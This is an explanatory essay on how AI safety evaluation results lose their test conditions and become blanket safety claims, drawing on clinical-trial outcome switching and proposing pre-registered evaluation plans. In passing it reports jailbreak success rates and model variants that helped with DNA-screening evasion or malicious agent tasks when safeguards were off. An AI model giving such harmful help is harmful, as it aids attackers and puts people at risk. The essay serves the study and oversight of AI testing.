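# How to report AI safety evaluations without turning limited results into general clearance

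## What a safety evaluation tests and how its conditions get lost

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause harm, how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it, or whether it treats groups of people differently. The tester, who may be a developer, a government body or an outside researcher, typically gives the model a set of questions or tasks, has a person or a second model grade the answers, and compares the score with a threshold for concern. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat them as the main evidence for oversight decisions.

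A score holds for the conditions that produced it, which include the model version, its instructions and tools, its compute limit and the grading method. All these conditions together are the evaluation's configuration. A general clearance is a claim that a model is safe, fair or incapable of something, made without stating the configuration tested. A developer can turn a score into a general clearance even while reporting every number accurately.

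### Three kinds of evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work on a virus or breaking into a company's network. The tester tries to bring out the model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. This process is called elicitation.

Tests of safeguards or behaviour measure what a model does when someone asks for harmful help, or when it works on a task unsupervised. The testing company Gray Swan runs many of these tests. For each model, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the safeguards, succeeds within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The one-attempt limit matters because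 an attacker who made fifty attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least once about half the time, if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

A bias evaluation tests whether a system treats or serves groups of people differently. For instance, a tester might submit the same job application under different names and compare the system's ratings.

One document often reports all three kinds of result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model in the company's category for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not in the one for novel weapons. When tested as an agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. On political prompts, it was slightly more even-handed than its predecessor. A good result of one kind is not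 evidence about the others, and calling a model "safe" doesn't show which kind is meant.

### The parts of a configuration

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists most of the parts below among the items developers should disclose when they report chemical and biological tests.

| Part | What it covers | How it can move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact snapshot under test | An early snapshot may be weaker than the released model |
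| Active safeguards | Refusal training, filters, removal of hazardous knowledge | Refusals can hide a capability |
| Prompts | Instructions, worked examples, attempts to get round refusals | A better prompt can raise the score of an unchanged model |
| Tools | Web search, databases, code execution, and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use them and work in many steps) | A model may fail alone and succeed with a tool |
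| Compute budget | Limits on time and on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes | A low ceiling cuts long attempts short |
| Sampling settings | Degree of randomness, number of attempts | More attempts mean more chances to succeed |
| Grader | A person or a model, with its instructions | A strict grader rejects answers that a lenient one accepts |
| Metric | Average, best run, share of items solved at least once, handling of refusals | The same answers yield different scores |
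| Threshold | The score at which the developer treats the capability as present | The same score can pass or fail |

A report should also identify the test itself. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, recommends giving each scored task an "evaluation pipeline card" that lists the benchmark, the portion used, the metric, the version and the exact grading procedure.

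Changing only a model's safeguards can reverse a result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one trained model that differed only in their safeguards. One test measured whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. With the biological filters switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of requests. After hearing of the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even with the filters off. With full production safeguards, every variant refused 100% of requests. A variant without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same task. The 100% refusal rate and the 69.8% score are both correct results for GPT-6.2 Astra, each under its own configuration.

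How a tester scores refusals can change the result of an evaluation, and this is easy to miss. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores. In a system card passage quoted in the LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a "conservative upper bound on performance". Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 50% by SecureBio's method, 70% by OpenAI's, and 30% if the tester counts refusals as failures. If the threshold is 60%, the model exceeds it only under OpenAI's method.

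### Model reports and thresholds

A developer publishes its tests in a model report, also called a model card or system card. The thresholds in the report usually come from a separate company framework that ties decisions to them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows this scheme, with separate chapters for the tests relevant to High and to Critical biological capability.

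Verdicts on thresholds are short and can leave out the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and states in its introduction that "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement." That sentence names the threshold, but the reader has to find the budgets, tools and numbers of attempts elsewhere. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its previous risk report and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, so the same model could in principle fall on different sides of a threshold in different months.

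Legal requirements have begun to apply to company safety frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

### An invented example: Model M

In this made-up example, the developer of Model M gives it a 100-item test of a dangerous capability and treats a score of 20% or more as a sign that the capability is present. Each row of the table adds to the row above it.

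| Configuration | Score | Against the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 12% | Below |
| With tools | 16% | Below |
| With a budget of 1M (one million) tokens | 19% | Below |
| With a budget of 10M tokens | 27% | Above |
| Five attempts at 10M tokens | 34% | Above |

The developer writes in the model report's summary that Model M is "below the threshold", which is correct for three of the five configurations.

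### "Can" and "cannot"

The 10M-token run shows that Model M can solve more than 20 of these 100 items, unless the grading was faulty or the answers had leaked into the model's training data. Lower scores in weaker configurations don't change that. The claim that Model M cannot solve more than 20 is much broader, because it covers every combination of prompt, tools and budget available to a user. Scores of 12%, 16% and 19% are consistent with that claim, but they are equally consistent with the 27% that follows.

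Kaur quantifies how much stronger a success is as evidence than a failure. If a test procedure has a 5% chance of reporting a false success, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 20. When successes are rare, a failure barely changes the odds that the model is incapable under any elicitation, however many prompts the tester tries.

Low scores are useful evidence, as Kaur argues. A clean result can be strong evidence about how often a model causes harm under a given procedure. If the question is whether harmful outputs occur in 1% or 0.5% of cases, 520 prompts with no harmful output provide about 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output does. The strength of the evidence also depends on the quality of the procedure. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of drawing harm out of a dangerous model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. Finding no harm then cuts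 the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If poor prompts and a small budget reduce the first figure to 20%, finding no harm cuts those odds by only a ninth. A rule-out claim, the conclusion that a model lacks a capability, therefore depends on how likely the test was to expose a model that had it.

Model M's 19% run might be a fair basis for a rule-out claim about outsiders if nobody outside the company could assemble the tools and pay for 10M tokens, but not if anyone can buy that many. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, calls a provider's capability evaluation "a *lower bound*, not an upper bound", and says providers should publish it as one, along with the elicitation conditions. The model may or may not be capable of more than the evaluation showed. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, gaps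 in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

A finding that a model "can" do something covers only the task tested. The evaluation guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that most metrics are proxies: a tester can measure whether a model supplies accurate protocols but cannot stage a biological attack. The gap between proxy and harm may be large. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers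 it unclear whether chemical and biological tests in general under- or overestimate the risk, partly because they examine single tools, while a real project might combine several.

### Four routes to general clearance

Model M's table can become "below the threshold" in four ways, none of which requires a wish to deceive. Choosing the configuration after seeing the results and leaving out unfavourable runs both require a decision by someone who knows the scores. Stopping elicitation early and dropping the conditions between the table and the press release can happen without anyone deciding anything.

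**Choosing the configuration after seeing the results.** The developer runs all five configurations, looks at the scores, and then decides that the 1M-token run is the one that counts. It will have respectable reasons, such as 1M tokens being closer to ordinary use or matching the previous model's test. Those reasons would have seemed less compelling if the 1M-token run had come out at 24%. This closely resembles outcome switching in clinical trials, where researchers report different outcomes from those they specified in advance without declaring the change.

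In Model M's case the configurations differ in real strength, but selection helps even when they do not. Imagine a model that truly succeeds on 23% of such items. By luck alone it will score below 20% on a 100-item test about one time in five. If the developer tries five independent configurations, each with that 20% chance, the chance that none falls below the threshold is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. The chance that at least one does is

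1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67,

or about 67%. A developer who is free to pick afterwards thus has two chances in three of holding a genuine passing score for a model that should fail. Real configurations are not independent, since they share a model and usually the same items, and an item that defeats the model once will probably defeat it again. The true figure would then normally lie somewhere between 20% and 67%.

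Suppose the team stops elicitation early because its report is due on Friday. It runs the first three configurations, which score 12%, 16% and 19%, and never sees the 27%. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluation teams working under intense time pressure on commercial schedules, which is enough to explain much of this without any bad motive. A team might also stop because it sees the score approaching 20%, and from outside the two cases look alike. Small shortfalls also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, calculate that if nine aspects of a test set-up each retained 90% of a model's performance, only 39% would be left. They acknowledge that treating the nine as independent is a simplification, because in practice a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

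A report can mislead by leaving out unfavourable runs. A developer may properly have named the 1M-token run as its main result beforehand, but never report the 10M-token configurations it also ran. Some exclusions are justified, such as when a tool crashed or the grader misread the format. But if the team looks for faults only in runs with unwelcome scores, its exclusions will all favour the result it wanted, even though everyone involved can sincerely think each one is justified. McCaslin and colleagues also warn against reporting only tests with safeguards switched on, which make a model look less dangerous than it may prove once someone finds a jailbreak. An omission does not prove concealment, though. Developers withhold some chemical and biological results because the details could help an attacker.

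An evaluation result can lose its conditions even when each writer shortens the previous account in good faith. Suppose the appendix records that Model M solved 19 of 100 items with tools, one attempt and a 1M-token budget. The summary writer has only one line and writes "below the threshold". Working from that summary, the press office announces that Model M cannot provide meaningful help with the task.

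The best measurements of this loss come from academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for studies that evaluated language models between 2022 and early 2026 and found 18,574. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on, but only 2.2% of abstracts did. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the particular models tested. They blame reporting norms and incentives and say they do not allege bad faith. Their corpus covers fields such as medicine, law and coding, where the typical danger is that readers underrate AI after a study of an old or badly equipped model. The percentages can't simply be applied to company safety reports, but qualifiers disappear between the methods and the abstract in the same way.

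A name alone can obscure what an evaluation tests. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The launch article says this in its first sentence, but a buyer who sees only a "safety" score in a comparison chart has no reason to suspect that it doesn't cover, for example, bias.

### Why a weak test favours the developer

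Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as those for coding or mathematics. Poor prompts, too small a budget or a grader that rejects correct answers all lower the score, so their engineers look for these faults. If anything, they overdo it. McCaslin and colleagues cite findings that companies tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same faults produce a result that suits the developer. A score above the threshold brings extra safeguards, more review and perhaps a later release, as in OpenAI's rule for High capability, while a score below it brings none of these. When a broken tool holds Model M at 16%, nobody with a launch date to meet has the commercial reason to question a low score that they would have in other evaluations, so testers have to question it themselves.

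This argument about incentives does not show that any particular developer has acted on them. Companies sometimes act against these incentives, as OpenAI does when it counts refusals as successes. Their reputations could also suffer if a model they cleared turns out to be dangerous. Still, the incentives exist in all three kinds of safety evaluation. Weak jailbreaks make safeguards look strong, and a bias test with too few people from a minority group will often miss a real disparity.

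## What medicine learned from switched outcomes and trial registries

Drug companies had a financial interest in their own test results long before AI developers did. Since the 1990s, medical researchers have documented how such interests distort published findings and have tried remedies, including reporting guidelines and public trial registries. Some of these have worked less well than their designers hoped.

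### Outcomes, protocols and registries

In a clinical trial, researchers give some patients a treatment and others an alternative, often a placebo, and compare what happens to them. Each thing the researchers measure is called an outcome. The primary outcome is the one the trial is mainly designed to test, such as deaths within a year. Secondary outcomes are other effects, and a trial may have a dozen of them. Researchers name both kinds in a protocol, the detailed plan they write before the trial starts. They also list these outcomes in a registry, a public database that dates each entry.

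The order matters, as it did with Model M's five configurations, because someone who chooses after seeing the results has several chances to be lucky. If a trial of a useless drug measures eight independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the conventional 5% test of statistical significance is about 34%, compared with 5% for a single primary outcome named beforehand.

Medicine's main guideline for reporting trials is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, which dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, a checklist of 30 items and a diagram that accounts for every participant. Under one item, authors should define each outcome by the specific measurement (such as systolic blood pressure), how it is analysed (such as the change since the start), how patients' results are combined (such as a median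 or a proportion) and the time point. An author who promises only to measure "blood pressure" can choose among many results later. Under another item, researchers may change their outcomes after the trial begins, but they should report and explain any important changes, including unplanned outcomes or analyses.

CONSORT covers only how trials are reported, so a paper can satisfy every item while describing a poor trial. It does seem to improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items. They add that this doesn't prove CONSORT was the cause.

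### Study 329

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with depression. The 275 participants in this trial, Study 329, took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo. The protocol named two primary outcomes at eight weeks. One was the average fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression severity. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or fell to 8 or less.

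*Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*, which draws on company documents that emerged in litigation, reports that a trial of paroxetine was negative on all eight outcomes specified in the protocol and positive for harm. Yet the 2001 paper on the trial called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression.

MDedge's *paroxetine found neither safe nor effective adolescent depression* summarises how critics think the paper reached its conclusion. The critics say the researchers introduced new outcome measures, blurred the line between primary and secondary outcomes, played down a nonsignificant difference on a primary outcome, and reversed their position on whether suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric events were related to the drug. Someone who read only the journal article would have had no reason to suspect that the successful measures had been added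 late.

The company then used the paper to promote the drug. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, it sent copies to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, an unapproved use, and a medical communications firm had ghostwritten the article. The article's authors deny that it was ghostwritten, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). New York's attorney general sued the company in 2004. In 2012 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including charges that it unlawfully promoted paroxetine for adolescents and helped publish a misleading article.

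A full reanalysis came only in 2015, when Joanna Le Noury and colleagues analyzed the original data according to the original protocol. Healio's *Reanalysis shows low efficacy, increased harms of paroxetine, imipramine for adolescent depression* (2015) reports that Hamilton scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and that the differences were not statistically significant. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the reanalysts read the original case report forms for 34% of the participants and found harms recorded under mild headings. They reclassified some events that the company had coded as "mood lability" as suicidality.

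The journal attached its first warning to the paper on 30 September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued its owner and its publisher. Other researchers had cited the paper 451 times by then. In the notice, the journal mentions "concerns that have been raised" but doesn't specify them. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). In early April the journal was still reviewing the paper and had not retracted it.

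### How COMPare checked 67 trials

Study 329 is a poor guide to ordinary trials because it is notorious and much of what outsiders know about it comes from lawsuits. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) studied ordinary trials by checking all 67 that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's public list of endorsers.

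For each of the 67 trials, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. No such protocol was public for 38 of them, so the team used the last registry entry from before the trial. One researcher listed every planned outcome and searched the paper and its appendices for it. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it. An outcome passed if the paper reported it in its planned role, or if the authors openly declared a change. A primary outcome reported as secondary without such a declaration did not pass. The team also counted outcomes that were in the paper but not in the plan, unless the authors had flagged them as new. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

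Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy, a figure that includes both serious and minor faults. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes, and 13 trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome altogether. Only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes were reported. The papers also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

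The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. In the letters, the team identified missing or new outcomes without commenting on anyone's motives or the risk to patients. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%).

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | What the journal did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | Posted all online and printed two; cautioned readers against COMPare's assessments |
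| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | Posted both online at once; formally corrected one paper |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Called the letters vague and repetitive |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | Printed them after 150 days on average, mostly with authors' replies; its editors gave no view |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT |

The *BMJ*'s 149-word correction was the only one that any of the journals issued over misreported outcomes.

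### The editors' objections

Editors at *Annals* said they relied mainly on protocols because registry entries are often vague, outdated or wrong. Goldacre and colleagues replied that they also preferred protocols, but that none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. The editors were right that registry entries can be poor. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes across two registries and a protocol. But authors with three lists can cite whichever one fits their results, so they should declare any mismatch. The team suggests that when an entry is too vague to check against, authors should say so in the paper.

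*Annals* also said that it had rechecked the papers and found nothing that would change how to interpret the trials. The team answered that CONSORT makes no exception for harmless switches, and that routinely tolerating them makes harmful ones easier to hide. COMPare counted undeclared changes but didn't judge whether any had altered a conclusion, so its data can't settle this disagreement or directly show how many findings were false. The best evidence the team cites is a 2015 systematic review. In the eight studies that examined whether switching favoured statistically significant results, it did so in half the trials.

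Both *JAMA* and *Annals* said that they checked papers against protocols during editorial review. Nobody outside the journals could confirm these private checks, and the papers *JAMA* published still reported only 82% of primary outcomes correctly. Readers could not always check for themselves either. One trial report in *Annals* stated that the protocol was available on request, but when the COMPare team requested it, the drug company Gilead answered that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the statement, and in April 2016 it began to require that protocols be published with every trial, a change it said it had already planned.

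Some of the other objections were weaker. The *New England Journal* said it lacked space, though papers in all five journals had included unplanned outcomes. It also suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which would take up to seven hours a trial. *Annals* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but CONSORT does not forbid changes.

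Disputes over single outcomes could depend on small details. The *New England Journal* told journalists that COMPare had made six errors about one hepatitis C trial. The COMPare team said all six charges were wrong, and that in one the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of 20 trial teams in a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*. Two of those replies deserve more sympathy than they received there. The researchers behind a *BMJ* trial objected to counting each time point as a separate outcome, a rule that had produced 21 undeclared outcomes in their paper alone. CONSORT supports the rule, since choosing among time points is another way to select results, but the total of 365 added outcomes depends heavily on it. The team behind a blood-pressure trial in *The Lancet* said they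 had fixed their analysis before unblinding, when no one yet knew which patients had received which drug. That is a real safeguard, because it is hard to favour a drug without knowing who took it, but it doesn't explain why they didn't mention in their paper the changes made after the trial began.

Goldacre's team was judging a dispute it was part of. But it put all its coding sheets online, where annoyed editors and authors had good reason to look for mistakes, and they found two among 756 discrepancies.

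### What registration changed

The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 under a 1997 law, but researchers were slow to use it until they risked not getting published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in 2004 that it would make advance registration a condition of publication. In 2005, the registration rate rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 law then made registration compulsory for many trials in the United States and provided for a database of results.

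In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had registered before publication, two (8%) found one.

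Another result suggests that selective reporting contributed to the earlier, higher share of positive trials. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present one of those measures as the primary outcome, the share of positive trials might have been about the same as before.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparisons don't account for it, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Nor does a loss of industry money, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, which should make positive results more likely if it has any effect. More precise trials should have detected more benefits, not fewer. A shortage of good new drugs is also an unlikely cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier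 studies had already examined. Improvements in ordinary heart care are a more plausible explanation, because they leave a new treatment less to add. So is the institute's choice of questions. It took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials and may have picked questions whose answers were more uncertain.

The authors say that their data cannot show that registration caused the fall. Date and registration coincide perfectly in the sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall equally well. The study also counts a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. It therefore gives little evidence about the effect of registering a plan before a trial starts. Null results are also common among big trials in general. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller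 Trials*, only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

Comparing journal articles with regulators' files on the same trials gives firmer evidence. Companies that want a drug approved must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their protocols in advance and the results of all their trials afterwards, so the agency's files show what journals left out. In 2008, Turner used these files to check 74 trials of 12 older antidepressants. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive. Most of the gap came from unpublished trials, though outcome switching added to it. In a later set of 105 antidepressant trials, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* counts ten negative trials that became positive in print because their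 authors omitted or switched outcomes.

Turner and colleagues then repeated the exercise on 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials had been published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) had been published in line with the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for the older drugs. Six remained unpublished. The last two were published only as a pooled analysis, which reached statistical significance only because it changed the method of handling patients who dropped out. The journals overstated the drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and the overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

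Reporting improved a lot after registration became compulsory. Turner and colleagues give the new rules much of the credit, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused a similar change. The sample is also small. All eight misreported or unpublished trials tested just two of the four drugs, so the behaviour of a couple of companies could explain much of the pattern.

Compliance has been patchy throughout. NEJM Clinician describes a check of 323 trials published in 2008, three years after major journals began requiring registration. Researchers had not registered 28% of them, had registered 14% only after the trial ended, and had entered inadequate details for another 12%. In 2022, Turner and colleagues wrote that many journals that claimed to require advance registration were still publishing trials without it. By then, American authorities had left uncollected more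 than $5 billion in potential fines for missing results. Accusations of misleading reporting also continue. In November 2026, Kennedy argued in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that a leading psychiatry journal had presented a failed antidepressant trial as a clear success.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Much of this applies to AI evaluations. A dated plan, if specific enough, would expose a developer who picked Model M's 1M-token run after seeing all five scores. CONSORT's definition of an outcome shows roughly how specific the plan must be. "Performance on the 100-item test" is as vague as "blood pressure". A usable plan would define the result as the share of the 100 items that the release version of Model M solves at least once in five attempts, with tools and a budget of 10M tokens per attempt. CONSORT's tolerance of declared changes is also worth copying.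 A tester who finds a broken tool halfway through should repair it and declare the deviation.

Drug trials and dangerous-capability evaluations differ most in which result the sponsor wants. A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, and the biases that Turner and colleagues measured all push towards finding one. An AI developer is better off if a dangerous-capability evaluation finds nothing. The closest parallel in Study 329 is therefore the handling of harms, where a low count suited the company and describing harms in mild terms was enough to produce one. Kaplan and Irvin's measure would also have to be reversed for AI evaluations. If registration curbed selective reporting, we would expect more reports of models over a threshold.

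Registration does not prevent careless testing. A company that runs a careless trial of a good drug will probably fail to show that it works, and may not get approval. But a careless test for dangerous capabilities favours the developer because it is more likely to miss them, even if the developer registers the test months ahead, follows the plan exactly and reports every number. A plan for an AI evaluation therefore has to justify how hard the testers will try to elicit those capabilities, as well as commit them to a metric.

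Medicine has met this problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a stated margin. Sloppy work can make two treatments look alike, so a weak test can help the sponsor there too. CONSORT has a separate extension for such trials, and there is a good case for treating capability evaluations separately too.

AI evaluations are also easy to repeat. A developer can secretly run one in an afternoon, look at the results, and then register it as a new study, which nobody could do with a trial on 275 adolescents. A registration date by itself doesn't prove that the results were still unknown when the developer filed the plan, so a registry for AI would need some record of earlier runs. AI testers can rarely offer the blood-pressure researchers' defence either, because they can usually see the scores as they come in. But quick runs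 also make results much easier to check. Outsiders did not reanalyse Study 329 until 2015, and they depended on the company's records. An outside tester with access to the same model version and tasks could rerun an AI evaluation in days, and could also try a larger budget.

Late corrections are less useful for AI models than for drugs because models are replaced sooner. *The Lancet* took five months on average to print a COMPare letter. That is slow even for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, but for an AI model, five months may be most of the time it is on sale. OpenAI, for example, published system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 in the same year, 2026. Checks on AI evaluations will therefore do the most good before release or within a few weeks of it.

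Researchers can usually publish a drug trial's whole protocol, but some details of AI tests are too dangerous to publish. The FDA's files offer a partial model. Companies filed their plans with the agency, which had no stake in the result, and Turner and colleagues could later compare its conclusions with those in the published papers. Private review by journals was less convincing because the editors who vouched for the papers had also chosen to publish them. A confidential plan can still constrain a developer if someone independent holds it and can say publicly whether the report matches it.

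In 2004, medical journals threatened to reject trials that hadn't been registered, but AI has no counterpart to that threat. Developers publish their own model reports, so no editor can turn one away because the evaluation wasn't registered. Regulators or large customers could make registration a condition of approval or purchase. Medicine's experience suggests that someone would need to enforce such a rule, since the trial registries never got full compliance even though both journals and the law backed them.

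## Registering the evaluation before it is run

A developer pre-registers an evaluation by filing a dated plan of its tests, metrics and decision rules before anyone knows the results. The developer can start from the template that *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes for behavioural experiments, which study how language models negotiate, reason or make moral choices. For a safety evaluation, the tester also has to name the harm at issue and say what the developer will do if the model reaches the threshold.

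### What to lodge

Vaccaro wants enough detail for another researcher to repeat the run. This requires the whole configuration, including the full wording of every prompt, the limit on retries and the rule for refusals. With the extra entries, a registration for Model M could fit on a page. The developer files it in two parts, the first before the release version of the model exists and the second just before the run.

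| Field | Entry for Model M | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A user without specialist training completes the dangerous task with the model's help | Initial |
| Test set | All 100 items, in a numbered version that nobody edits after filing | Initial |
| Configurations | Five, from one attempt without tools to five attempts with tools; the strongest gives the main result | Initial |
| Token budget | 10M per attempt in the main configuration | Initial |
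| Samples | Five attempts at each item in the main configuration, one in the others | Initial |
| Grader | Two specialists who don't know which configuration produced an answer; a third settles disagreements | Initial |
| Metric | Share of items solved at least once; an item refused on every attempt counts as solved | Initial |
| Threshold | 20% | Initial |
| Decision rule | If any configuration reaches 20%, the developer treats the capability as present | Initial |
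| Stopping rule | The run ends after all planned attempts; staff repeat an attempt only if a tool crashes, and log both | Initial |
| Model version | The release snapshot, with safeguards switched off | Final |
| Prompts and scaffold | Full text and code attached | Final |
| Exploratory runs so far | 14 prompts and three scaffolds, on 30 separate practice items; best score 5 of 30 | Final |

The 20% threshold is assumed here because choosing a threshold is a separate problem. The decision rule covers all five configurations because, as Vaccaro recommends, a study that tests several settings should list them all beforehand, report them all, and fix how their results will be combined.

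The stopping rule can change the verdict. The model in the earlier example, with a true success rate of 23%, scores below the threshold by luck about one time in five. Suppose the testers check the score after 25 items, stop if it is below 20%, and otherwise continue to 100. The chance of a passing score then rises to about 38%.

### Keeping exploration free

Testers cannot know the best prompt for a model before trying some, so they need an exploratory phase before the confirmatory run. During exploration, they can try any prompt, tool or budget. The developer will then compare the result of the confirmatory run with the threshold. Filing the registration in two parts allows for both phases.

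If the developer makes the initial filing before it finishes training the release version, no scores for that version can exist. This timing is better evidence than a signed statement that testing hasn't begun, although scores from earlier snapshots may still have influenced the plan. In the final filing, the developer adds what the testers learned while exploring. The developer may add configurations or raise budgets at that point, but may not remove configurations or lower budgets.

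Vaccaro also allows plans with several stages, provided the researcher sets the rule for moving between them in advance. In one of the paper's examples, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy falls below 20%. Model M's developer could commit to using whichever prompt and scaffold score highest on the practice items. Without such a rule, the testers could explore thoroughly and then register a mediocre prompt.

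Exploratory results deserve more weight in AI safety evaluations than in psychology, where an unplanned finding is tentative until a planned study confirms it. A model's success at a task is strong evidence that it has the capability, even if nobody planned the test, so the developer should commit to reporting any exploratory score that reaches the threshold.

### Proving the date of a private plan

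Developers can register plans for most bias evaluations on a public site such as OSF Registries, which Vaccaro recommends and which holds more than 100,000 study plans. When a plan is too dangerous to publish, as many biological and cyber plans will be, the developer has to prove the plan's date some other way.

A developer can deposit its evaluation plan with an outside custodian, such as an auditor or a government institute, who records the date, keeps the text private and later states publicly whether the model report matches it. Some outside reviews already work on similar terms. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose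 that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. A custodian needs the same right to disclose redactions and should also be independent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and advises against teams that depend entirely on AI companies' continued cooperation.

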